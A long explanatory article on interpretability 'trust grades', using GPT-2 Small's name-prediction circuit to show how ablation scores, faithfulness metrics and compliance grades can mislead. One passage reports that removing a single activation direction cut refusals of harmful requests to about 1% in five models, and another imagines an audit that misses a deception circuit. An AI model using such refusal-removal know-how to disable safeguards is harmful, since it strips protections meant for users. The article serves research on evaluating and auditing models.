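# Trust grades for explanations of AI models: what interpretability tools can and cannot certify

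## What a trust grade for an explanation is

A trust grade is a letter, tier or score that is meant to indicate how far a person can rely on an explanation of an AI model's behaviour. An "explanation" here is a statement of which inputs, internal parts or steps of the model produced its output. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, have built tools that generate such statements automatically, and some print a grade next to the result. The grade usually comes from ablation tests, in which the tool switches off parts of the network and records how the output changes.

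Much of this work uses one small example. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary". Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed 50 sentences of this kind, attributed the answer to six small parts of the network, explained the finding in plain English and gave the explanation a score of 36%. The website of Glassbox, an open-source toolkit for compliance paperwork, shows the same sentence with a partly overlapping list of parts, a score of 0.89 out of 1 and the line "Grade A · Compliant". Glassbox's documentation gives a score of 0.49 for that sentence, and all three scores are called F1.

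### Inside the example

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words; "Mary" is one token. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes a logit, a raw score for that token as the next one, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Since only two names are serious candidates here, researchers track the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the natural logarithm of the probability of "Mary" divided by the probability of "John". Mahale measured an average difference of 3.36, which makes "Mary" about 29 times as probable as "John". When the names were swapped in the sentence, the average was −3.53, so the output depends on who gives and who receives.

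The model computes logits from tokens in 12 successive layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the sentence, and a block that transforms the information at each position separately. A part's activations are the numbers it produces while the model processes a text. Researchers label heads by layer and by number within the layer, counting from zero, so L9H9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer. Of Mahale's six heads, L9H9 had the largest share of the effect on the logit difference, at 17.4%, followed by L8H10 at 12.3% and L7H3 at 10.3%. Together, the six accounted for 61.4%.

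A circuit is a set of parts and connections that carries out a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped the circuit for this task and listed 26 heads in it. Their account has three main steps. First, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Heads in the middle layers then pass this signal on, which steers later heads away from "John". Finally, the name movers, including L9H9, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To test such a claim, researchers ablate a head by replacing its activation with a neutral value or one from other inputs, then measure how far the logit difference falls. Wang and colleagues used the head's average activation over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who and keeps the grammar.

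Some tools work with features instead of heads. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a unit in an auxiliary network, that people can label, for example as "name that has already occurred". Many tools find features by training a replacement model, a more readable network that imitates part of the original, and then trace the circuit in the replacement. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that the replacement is approximate, so the circuit may cover only part of what the original does.

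### Faithfulness, plausibility and completeness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions: faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A further property, completeness, means that the explanation leaves out nothing that matters to the behaviour.

Suppose a small loan-screening model refuses an application if the applicant's income is below a threshold or their postcode is on a list, and nothing else affects its output. One applicant fails both checks.

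| Explanation of the refusal | Faithful | Plausible | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The applicant missed earlier repayments" (the model has no data on repayments) | no | yes | no |
| "Unit 12 exceeded 0.4" (unit 12 carries the postcode check) | yes | no | no |
| "Income, postcode, age and the number of vowels in the surname caused it" | no | no | yes |

An applicant is most likely to get a fourth explanation, "the income was too low". It is faithful about the factor it mentions, and anyone would believe it, but it leaves out the postcode list.

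Plausibility is the easiest of the three to produce without looking at the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the Mary and John circuit that GPT-5 wrote, with head numbers and a step-by-step mechanism. The account presents these as the heads reported in earlier work, which it credits to Anthropic, although the original study came from Redwood Research. The error is minor and doesn't make the account any less plausible, and GPT-5 needed no measurements of GPT-2 Small to write it.

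*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of their own answers are plausible by default because of how developers train them. But *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility, as judged by GPT-4o, and faithfulness, as measured by intervening on activations. It covers two datasets and warns that the sample is small. Even if the correlation holds up, it concerns averages across models, so it is of little help in grading a single explanation.

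### Completeness is not comprehensiveness

People often confuse comprehensiveness with completeness. Comprehensiveness measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the tester ablates the parts that the explanation cites. Sufficiency measures how much of the behaviour those parts account for without the rest of the model. The F1 scores above are the harmonic mean of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Completeness concerns the parts that the explanation does not cite.

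If we switch off the income check in the loan model, the model still refuses, because the postcode check is enough by itself. The explanation "the income was too low" therefore has a comprehensiveness of zero. Its sufficiency is 100%, because the income check alone also produces a refusal. If we change the model's rule from "or" to "and", so that it refuses only when both checks fail, switching off the income check turns the refusal into an approval, and comprehensiveness rises to 100%. The explanation still omits the postcode. So although low comprehensiveness is a good sign that something is missing, an explanation with high comprehensiveness can still be incomplete.

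GPT-2 Small resembles the "or" version. Mahale reports a sufficiency of 100% for the six heads and a comprehensiveness of 22%, so removing all six heads that the explanation cited left, on average, 78% of the logit difference. (The 61.4% given earlier comes from a different calculation, which tests the heads one at a time.) Wang and colleagues found the same effect in 2022. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying.

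Wang and colleagues' own test for completeness is much more demanding than a single ablation. The circuit and the full model must perform alike after the tester removes any set of the circuit's heads from both. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time, but failed when they searched for damaging combinations. In those cases, the gap between the circuit and the model reached up to 87% of the original logit difference.

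Papers name these measures differently, so anyone comparing two grades should go by the calculations rather than the names. Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" for whether the circuit alone performs about as well as the whole model, which is close to sufficiency. Barez and colleagues' "necessity score" is the same measure as comprehensiveness.

### Three readings of one letter

A reader who sees "Grade A" beside the Mary and John sentence could take it to mean that the explanation is accurate, that it is complete, or that the model's answer is right and the system is safe to use. Only the first two are about the explanation, and an explanation can name real causes but leave most of the behaviour unexplained, as with the six heads.

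The third reading fails more badly, because F1 measures how the logit difference responds to ablation and has no term for whether the answer is correct or harmless. An explanation of a wrong answer can be accurate, and such explanations are often the most useful. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, and GPT-2 Small scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. The error rate on ordinary sentences also depends on how errors are counted. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on the task, whereas Mahale found 100% on 50 sentences. Wang and colleagues counted only whether "Mary" outscored "John", and a stricter count probably accounts for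 much of the gap.

Good predictions can also come with empty explanations. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues trained models to classify malnutrition levels in Madagascar and used standard tools to identify which data fields had driven each prediction. One model separated the classes almost perfectly, with an AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.992, but for some cases the tool gave every field an importance of zero.

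On safety, Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and concludes that there is none. The team's explanation could be entirely accurate even if such a circuit exists in the other 70%. Putting the word "Compliant" next to a letter grade encourages readers to draw the same kind of unsupported conclusion. According to Glassbox's documentation, the toolkit's outputs are neither a declaration of conformity nor a guarantee of compliance, but few people who see the grade will have read that disclaimer.

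### A measured average is not a certificate

Nearly all the numbers so far are averages over a sample. Mahale's 22% comprehensiveness is an average over 50 sentences, with a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points. Comprehensiveness was below 15% for 34% of the sentences and above 25% for 36%. A reader can't tell from the average where a particular sentence falls.

A certificate is a proved statement that holds for every case in a stated set. For this task, it might state that for every sentence built from these fifteen templates and this list of names, replacing everything outside the circuit changes the logit difference by less than 0.5. A single counterexample would refute it. The average change can be below 0.5 even when some sentences are counterexamples. A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule them out, because it describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread of cases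 around it.

People still use "certification" loosely. Ralinirina and colleagues have "Trust Certification" in their title, but their Trust Score averages two measurements over 30 test cases: how stable the explanation is when noise disturbs the input, and how much the fields it names matter to the prediction. The text says that a value near 1 on the second measurement means masking the most important fields noticeably shifts the prediction, but the printed formula gives 1 when masking them changes nothing. One tool's top three fields scored 0.984, which the paper presents as proof of their importance, although by the formula masking them moved the prediction by less than 2%. Glassbox offers "reliability certificates" that check whether a shortcut formula for ranking heads is accurate enough on a given sentence, which is a sensible check on the arithmetic but proves nothing about the explanation.

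### Who wants grades

Researchers want trust grades so they can compare methods and know which published findings they can build on. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes labels from A to E and a checklist for claims that a few attention heads perform a task. Compliance staff have a more immediate need, since European law requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems and toolkits such as Glassbox are advertised as able to draft it.

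Auditors need a stricter standard, that a second competent analyst would reach the same conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on the Mary and John task by running the analysis under thousands of combinations of settings, each drawn from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim about how the model works, and two claims picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. A high grade for either claim would be of little use to an auditor who did not know about the other.

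People who act on a model's output will rarely see an ablation result, and the grade may be all they have. In the Madagascar case, these people are policymakers, nutrition officers and field workers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness to such people as separate from plausibility and faithfulness, and warns that unfaithful explanations can give them unjustified confidence in the output. A grade can increase that confidence even if it provides no new evidence.

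A reader can learn something true from a trust grade only if a worse explanation could have received a worse grade.

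## Stating exactly what is being graded

A worse explanation can get a worse grade only if it makes a claim definite enough to fail a test. On the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues list 26 attention heads, Mahale names six, and He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, need only three. All of them can be right because they make different claims, so a grade for "the circuit" is meaningful only if the grader specifies which claim it applies to. Wang and colleagues looked for every head that contributes, down to those accounting for about 1% of the logit difference. Mahale's six heads had a sufficiency of 100%. He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that can carry the answer from one sentence into another.

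### Five things to settle before the test

1. The behaviour, stated as a measurement. GPT-2 Small almost always scores "Mary" above "John", but it gives "Mary" an average probability of only 49%. An explanation of the first fact need not explain the second.
2. The model and the inputs. Wang and colleagues built their account on 15 sentence templates. When they repeated both names, some middle-layer heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the account does not cover. The exact version of the model matters too. He and colleagues studied ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their random seed. All ten did the task with 91 to 99% accuracy, but one head was enough to carry the answer in two of the runs, while in another the smallest set they found had five.
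3. The level of description, such as heads, features or the steps of an algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, borrow an example from philosophy about a bird trained to peck at anything red. "It pecked because the target was crimson" is misleading, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too.
4. The kind of claim, for which the next part of this section gives a ladder.
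5. The tolerated error, meaning how often or by how much the explanation may miss and still pass.

The last item can decide the result, though analysts often treat it as a formality. He et al. copied the outputs of a few heads from a donor sentence, in which the other name was the right answer, and counted a success if GPT-2 Small then preferred the donor's answer. With a threshold of 90%, three heads together pass and no pair does. The usual practice is to estimate the success rate on a batch of prompts and compare it with the threshold. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method wrongly accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. He et al. instead kept drawing prompts until the evidence was strong enough to limit false acceptances to 5%. The number of prompts this takes grows with the inverse square of the distance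 between the success rate and the threshold, so halving the distance requires about four times as many prompts.

The analyst has to make all five choices before seeing the results. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that an analyst who drops each measure that fails and reports the one that succeeds has carried out a search, and the eventual success is not evidence.

### A ladder of claims

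The results in the last column come from Wang and colleagues, except for the first, which is Mahale's.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Result on the Mary and John task |
|---|---|---|
| These parts affect the output | Changing them shifts the output more than changing comparable parts does | L9H9 has 17.4% of the total effect |
| They are enough for it | The behaviour survives when the analyst ablates everything else | The 26 heads alone come within 13% of the full logit difference |
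| They are needed for it | The behaviour disappears when the analyst ablates them | Ablating all the name movers costs only 5% |
| They compute it in this way | Changing one step of the supposed computation changes the output as the explanation predicts | The position of the repeated name matters much more than which name it is |
| Nothing else matters | A search through the uncited parts, singly and in combination, finds nothing that changes the result | The 26 heads fail the hardest test |

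Correlation is weaker than any of these. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. Activations in some layer can predict refusal even if the model doesn't use that information there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested, but this doesn't show that they are *the* refusal mechanism.

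The order is only rough, because "enough" and "needed" don't imply each other. In the loan model, the income check is enough but not needed under the "or" rule, and needed but not enough under the "and" rule.

An analyst who claims that some parts of a model are needed must also state what was held fixed. Each name mover has a large effect if the other heads keep their normal activity, but even all the name movers together have little effect if the backup heads can change their activity in response. Joshi and colleagues add that a claim of need is about a particular input (without these parts, this output would have been different), so an average over many prompts can't establish it. Such claims are usually hard to establish because nobody can replay the same case. This is less of a problem for a neural network, because an analyst can run the same sentence again, but the analyst must still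 choose what to hold fixed.

The fourth claim needs its own evidence, because heads can pass the first three tests under a wrong description. For example, the circuit's early heads detect that "John" appears twice and mainly pass on where the name first occurred, though it would be natural to describe them as passing on the name itself. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences. The logit difference hardly changed when the other sentence repeated a different name in the same position. When they altered the position signal, it fell nearly as far as when they disrupted the next heads in the chain.

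Even when an intervention has the expected effect, the information it targets may not be the cause. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying an expert favoured a wrong option, and later asked them to explain their answers. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted the expert's option almost perfectly, and intervening on it changed the explanation step. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert favoured. A failed control supports only the verdict "not established", because the model may use the information in some other way.

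"Nothing else matters" is the hardest claim to prove because it covers every alternative. A single example proves that some set of three heads is enough, but proving that no pair is enough requires ruling out every pair. In larger models, He and colleagues needed between 32 and 45,000 interventions to show that some set of heads was enough, and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out all pairs.

Verbs are a poor guide to which claim an author is making, so it is safer to grade the stated measurement. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that 53.5% of claims used language that could imply more than the method supported. That figure is uncertain, because language models did the coding and the main one found only 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt. The paper's inconsistent treatment of "encodes" is stronger evidence. Its coding rules put the word on the top rung of the causal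 ladder, while its checklist for authors puts it on the bottom rung.

### A validation score is not an identification argument

A validation score records the result of the analyst's intervention, while an identification argument gives the assumptions under which only the proposed mechanism could have produced that result.

Suppose an analyst who doesn't know the loan model's rule says that unit 12 reads the postcode. In the test file, every applicant from a listed postcode is also under 30. Switching off unit 12 turns refusals into approvals for exactly these applicants (leaving aside those with low incomes), so the explanation gets full marks. "Unit 12 reads the applicant's age" would get the same marks, and testing a thousand more applicants like these would not show which explanation is right. The analyst's explanation assumes that nothing else varies with the postcode, and the score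 does not test that assumption.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers often report a validation score instead of stating the identification assumptions behind their causal claims. They audited ten papers, chosen by hand and coded by one person. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did the same but added caveats. The remaining two separated them, and both were critiques of interpretability methods.

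For a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, and judged that 19 or 26 substituted validation for identification, depending on the rule for settling disagreements. Lin and Liu warn that these counts are sensitive to the coding rules. The coders' agreement was also modest. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 on substitution and 0.26 on disclosure. A bigger problem is that the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They couldn't tell from these whether the main text had a section on assumptions, so "0 of 30" is weak evidence, even though Lin and Liu treat it as their firmest result. Lin and Liu's verdict on Wang and colleagues also seems harsh. They record no falsifiability test, but Wang and colleagues searched for combinations of heads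 that would break their own circuit, and reported finding them.

The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts, and the norm that Lin and Liu propose is reasonable. Authors should:

- say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim;
- name the identification strategy behind it;
- number the assumptions in the main text, with reasons and evidence for each;
- give, for each core assumption, a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it;
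- explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

For the Mary and John circuit, Lin and Liu would list three assumptions: the circuit includes every relevant path, patching does not activate parallel circuits, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. When the intervention is ablation, the backup name movers are a clear problem for the second assumption. A grade based on an ablation score holds only under assumptions like these. If an author lists none, the score supports little more than the claim that the parts affect the output.

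### What a faithfulness score depends on

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. The analyst matches each variable in the algorithm to a set of activations, makes corresponding changes to both, and checks whether the results agree. An exact match is all or nothing, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version:

score = S[ Sim(network after change *i*, algorithm after change *i*) ], with *i* drawn from P

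Sim measures how similar the two results are, P sets how often each intervention comes up, and S summarises the Sim values, for instance as an average. In one common score, interchange intervention accuracy, the interventions copy activations from other inputs, Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and S is the average.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a model that adds whole numbers and an algorithm that can add only multiples of ten. The analyst compares them by rounding every number down to a multiple of ten. The model adds 17 and 25 to get 42, which becomes 40, whereas the algorithm adds 10 and 20 to get 30. The error is 10 for the 45 of 100 possible pairs of last digits that add up to ten or more, and zero for the rest, so the average error is 4.5. The same explanation has an accuracy of 55% if Sim counts exact matches, and an error of 10 if S takes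 the worst case. If P includes only numbers that end in 0 to 4, the explanation has no error.

Geiger and colleagues want this flexibility because some uses require a perfect match on certain inputs and others don't. But it is a hazard for a single grade, because two grades are comparable only if all three choices are the same, and someone who wants an A can pick the choices that produce it.

### Several virtues, or one purpose

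*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that fit is only one of the properties that make an explanation likely to be true. In its Explanatory Virtues Framework, a valid explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain and make testable predictions. The framework then compares valid explanations on about a dozen virtues drawn from the philosophy of science, and marks three as most important: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. Simplicity can mean few entities, a short description or a short program, and these measures may rank explanations differently. Fruitfulness is how well an explanation predicts data that its author had not seen. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve its balance of fit and complexity. Formally, it is at a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity, where accuracy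 is the probability it gives to the observed data.

The Mary and John circuit shows why fit alone can mislead. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller one that leaves out the backup heads, among others. The smaller circuit fit better, coming within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. But the smaller circuit diverged from the model when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads from both it and the model, a test that the 26-head circuit passed. Grading fit, simplicity and robustness separately would lose less information than a single grade, which would also need weights that Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't offer.

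A pragmatist would ask only whether the explanation serves its purpose. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Neel Nanda and others, who propose that researchers choose measurable tasks as proxies for their ultimate goal and judge progress by success on those tasks. A result from He and colleagues is a good argument for this view. In each of five language models, they found a direction whose removal cut refusals of harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Anyone worried about refusals as a safeguard needs to know this, whether or not the direction "represents" refusal.

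Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task carries over to the real goal only if the evidence rules out explanations that would succeed at the task but fail at the goal. Their argument is convincing for an explanation that has to hold on new inputs, but less so for one that helps an engineer fix a single bug. On the pragmatic view, a grade applies to an explanation only for a particular purpose, so a "B" for finding sentences that confuse GPT-2 Small does not justify putting the explanation in a compliance file.

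### One sentence, three claims

"GPT-2 predicts Mary because head L9H9 attends to Mary" combines an observation, an effect and a mechanism. For GPT-2 Small on Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, it could become the following claims, with thresholds chosen here for illustration:

1. At the end of the sentence, L9H9 attends more to the name that occurs once than to the repeated name, in at least 95% of sentences. Observation is enough to test this. Wang and colleagues found that the name movers give the right name 59% of their attention on average, which is encouraging but doesn't settle how often the claim holds.
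2. Replacing L9H9's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names lowers the logit difference by at least 10% on average, and by more than doing the same to a random head in that layer. This needs ablation, with the other heads free to respond. Mahale's 17.4% points in the right direction, although it is a share of the total effect and not the same measurement.
3. L9H9 has this effect because of where it attends. If an experimenter redirects its attention from "Mary" to "John" and changes nothing else, the head's output favours "John" in at least 95% of sentences. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name, and that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. This is strong support, but it is a calculation from the head's weights and does not redirect attention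 in the running model.

One of these claims can be true when the other is false. Wang and colleagues also found two heads, called "negative name movers", that attend to names in the same way but lower the score of the name they attend to. The first claim could be true of such a head, but "GPT-2 predicts Mary because of it" would still be false.

Many readers will also misread "because" as meaning that L9H9 is enough for the answer, or that GPT-2 Small would not choose "Mary" without it. He and colleagues found that no single head is enough at the 90% threshold, and the model still prefers "Mary" after losing L9H9 and the other name movers together.

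## Measuring an explanation by ablation

The two formulas that turn "these parts are enough" and "these parts are needed" into numbers are older than their use on circuits. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, set them out for explanations that highlight words in a text. Suppose a model labels a film review "positive", and the explanation highlights the words that supposedly led to the label. The tester runs the model again without those words, and then on those words alone:

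- comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlighted words)
- sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the label it chose for the whole text. If p is 0.90 for the whole review, 0.30 without the highlighted words and 0.85 for those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85). Both are drops in probability, so a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and *low* sufficiency. Circuit researchers usually reverse the sufficiency scale so that 100% is best.

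Some tools give every word an importance score instead of highlighting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. They also ran the test on random scores for comparison. They called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. The F1 score in their benchmark measures overlap with words that people marked, which is closer to plausibility. The F1 score that combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness came later.

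### Six heads and fifty sentences

Mahale adapted the formulas to attention heads, with the logit difference (LD) in place of the probability:

- sufficiency = sum of the cited heads' contributions ÷ LD(clean)
- comprehensiveness = 1 − LD(cited heads ablated) ÷ LD(clean)
- F1 = 2 × sufficiency × comprehensiveness ÷ (sufficiency + comprehensiveness)

"Clean" means the ordinary sentence. The 50 sentences came from putting 25 pairs of names into two templates, one about a drink in a store and one about a flower in a park. Each had a corrupted version with the names swapped.

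To choose the heads, Mahale ran GPT-2 Small on the corrupted sentence, copied in one head's activation from the clean run, and measured how far the logit difference moved towards its clean value:

effect = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) ÷ (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

The full distance from −3.53 on corrupted sentences to 3.36 on clean ones is 6.89. L9H9's 17.4% is therefore a shift of about 1.2, so the model still scores "John" higher. The six largest head effects add up to 61.4%.

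Using the three formulas, Mahale got the 100% sufficiency, 22% comprehensiveness and 36% F1 given earlier. The F1 is well below the ordinary average of 61% because it is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs.

### Why the same heads score 61.4% and 100%

The two percentages have different denominators. The total effect of 61.4% is a shift of 4.23 in the logit difference, out of a possible 6.89. The sufficiency formula instead divides by the clean logit difference of 3.36, and 4.23 is 126% of 3.36. Mahale doesn't define a head's "contribution", but if it means this shift, a cap would produce the published sufficiency of 100%. A cap would also explain why the standard deviation of sufficiency is exactly 0.0 over 50 sentences, which would be very odd for a measured quantity.

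Whatever the exact definition, this sufficiency is a sum of contributions from separate heads, not the result of running the six heads with the other 138 switched off. The sum can replace that run only if the heads' effects add up, which they don't when heads back each other up. The result also depends on the baseline. Adding the same 4.23 to the corrupted value of −3.53 gives 0.70, about a fifth of the clean logit difference. So the same measurements could support "fully sufficient" or "just enough to change the answer".

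*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) directly tests whether a circuit is enough to produce the model's behavior. It replaces the activity on every connection outside the circuit with activity from other inputs, then records how often the right token ranks first, in the top five or in the top ten. An explanation needs a test of this kind before a grader accepts that the parts it cites are enough.

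### Six random heads do about as well

Mahale's results table also has a row for six heads picked at random:

| Heads | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six cited heads | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Heads ranked by attention pattern | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Six random heads | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

The paper presents the result as a 75% improvement over the attention-based method and does not discuss the random heads, which score only 0.4 points lower. Comprehensiveness has a standard deviation of 17.3 over 50 sentences, so its standard error is about 2.4 points, enough to change F1 by about 3 points. The 0.4-point lead is therefore no evidence that the cited heads are better than random ones.

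The cited heads score lowest on comprehensiveness. Their small lead in F1 comes entirely from sufficiency, which no one measured by running the circuit. Backup heads could explain the low comprehensiveness, since they compensate for lost name movers but not for lost heads in general. But in that case the measure penalises a correct explanation, and F1 still doesn't distinguish it from a random one. The patching results support the weaker claim that each of these heads affects the output.

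Mahale also added a seventh head, L10H10, which was among the top contributors in 82% of the cases with low comprehensiveness. F1 fell to 34.4%. If sufficiency stayed at 100%, comprehensiveness must have dropped to about 21%, so ablating seven heads did slightly less damage than ablating six.

### Six choices in every ablation test

Mahale doesn't state what replaced the activity of the ablated heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists the type of replacement among six choices researchers make when they test a circuit. The paper compares seven earlier studies, and no two made all six choices the same way.

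| Choice | What the tester decides |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Whether to divide the network into layers, heads, neurons or features |
| Component | Whether to replace a part's whole output (a node), only what it sends to one later part (an edge), or a complete path from input to output (a branch) |
| Value | What to put in place of the original activity |
| Token positions | Whether to ablate at every token, or only where the explanation gives the part no role |
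| Direction | Whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one |
| Set | Whether to change the cited parts or everything else |

Combining direction and set gives four tests. In a clean run, ablating the cited parts should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else should preserve it. In a corrupted run, restoring the cited parts should bring the behaviour back, and restoring everything else should not. Ablating everything else and restoring the cited parts are both meant to show that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but restoring is the less strict test, because the clean signal can also travel onwards through connections that the explanation never mentioned.

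### How far one change moves the score

Miller and colleagues retested Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, using the original measure:

logit difference recovered = LD(circuit alone) ÷ LD(full model) × 100%

Wang and colleagues had obtained 87%. They ablated whole heads at specific token positions and used average activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues varied these settings:

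- **Component.** Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. With position-specific edges, the median was well over 100%. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so this version matches their hypothesis best.
- **Value.** Activity from a single other sentence gave lower scores than average activity. The difference was clear for whole heads (p = 0.00001) but not statistically significant for edges.
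- **Token positions.** Ablating at every position lowered the score.
- **Sample behind the average.** The more sentences they averaged over, the higher the score. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.
- **Name order.** Sentences that begin with the repeated name ("When John and Mary…, John gave") scored higher than those that begin with the other name.

The same circuit scored above 100% under some combinations of settings, which means it favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Under others it scored below 0%, which means it favored "John".

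The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each sentence and then averaging gives substantially higher scores. For example, if the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5, the ratio of the averages is 85%. The average of the ratios is 288%, because the second sentence has a ratio of 500%.

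Scores also vary widely between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. A tool that prints a grade next to one sentence should therefore test that sentence rather than rely on the average.

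Another circuit they tested, in which a language model recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball, shows why the lowest possible score matters. When they ablated the entire model with average activity, it still got about 33% right, which is what guessing would achieve. With activity from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it got 0%, because the replacement pushed it towards a wrong answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a formula that subtracts this floor:

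faithfulness = (score of circuit − score of fully ablated model) ÷ (score of full model − score of fully ablated model)

Suppose the full model is always right and a circuit is right 60% of the time. The circuit's faithfulness is 60% if the floor is 0%, but only 40% if the floor is 33%.

### The ablation is part of the claim

Miller and colleagues argue that changing the ablation changes the task the circuit has to perform, so these differences are not just measurement noise. Their clearest evidence is a tiny network whose correct circuit is known, because a program called Tracr compiled the network from known code. At each position, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activity with zeros destroys the information, so the connection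 belongs in the circuit, but it can be left out if the replacement is activity from another input, which changes nothing.

Earlier researchers had run three automatic circuit finders on this network and concluded that all three missed part of the correct circuit. The finders ablated parts of the network by replacing their activity with activity from other inputs, but the researchers' reference circuit was based on replacing it with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three finders recovered the circuit perfectly.

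The same applies to the Mary and John example. Setting activations to zero also removes whatever makes GPT-2 Small predict a name next, so a circuit has to include that mechanism to pass. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences means the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. Both tests are valid, but a score on one does not support a claim about what the other measures.

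### What to put in place of the original activity

Li and Janson explain why the replacement value has such a large effect. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), they distinguish two ways in which ablation does damage. Deletion removes information that the model was using, which is what the tester wants to measure. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, either by making the model treat the input as a different one or by giving later parts signals that contradict each other. Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces a part's activity with the constant that does the least damage:

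a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the part set to a, original model)

L measures how much the two sets of output probabilities differ. No formula gives a*, so it is estimated by starting from the average activity and adjusting it by gradient descent. By definition, no other constant does less damage than a*. Random replacements chosen independently of the input can't do less damage on average either, because the average damage over many values can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

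The last column gives the damage from the optimal constant as a percentage of the damage from each other method, for the median head or block on the Mary and John task.

| Method | Replacement | Main weakness | Damage from optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Zero is an arbitrary value | 11.1% |
| Noise | Original activity plus random noise | Some of the original information survives | not compared |
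| Mean | Average over a set of inputs | The part may never take this value in normal use | 33.0% |
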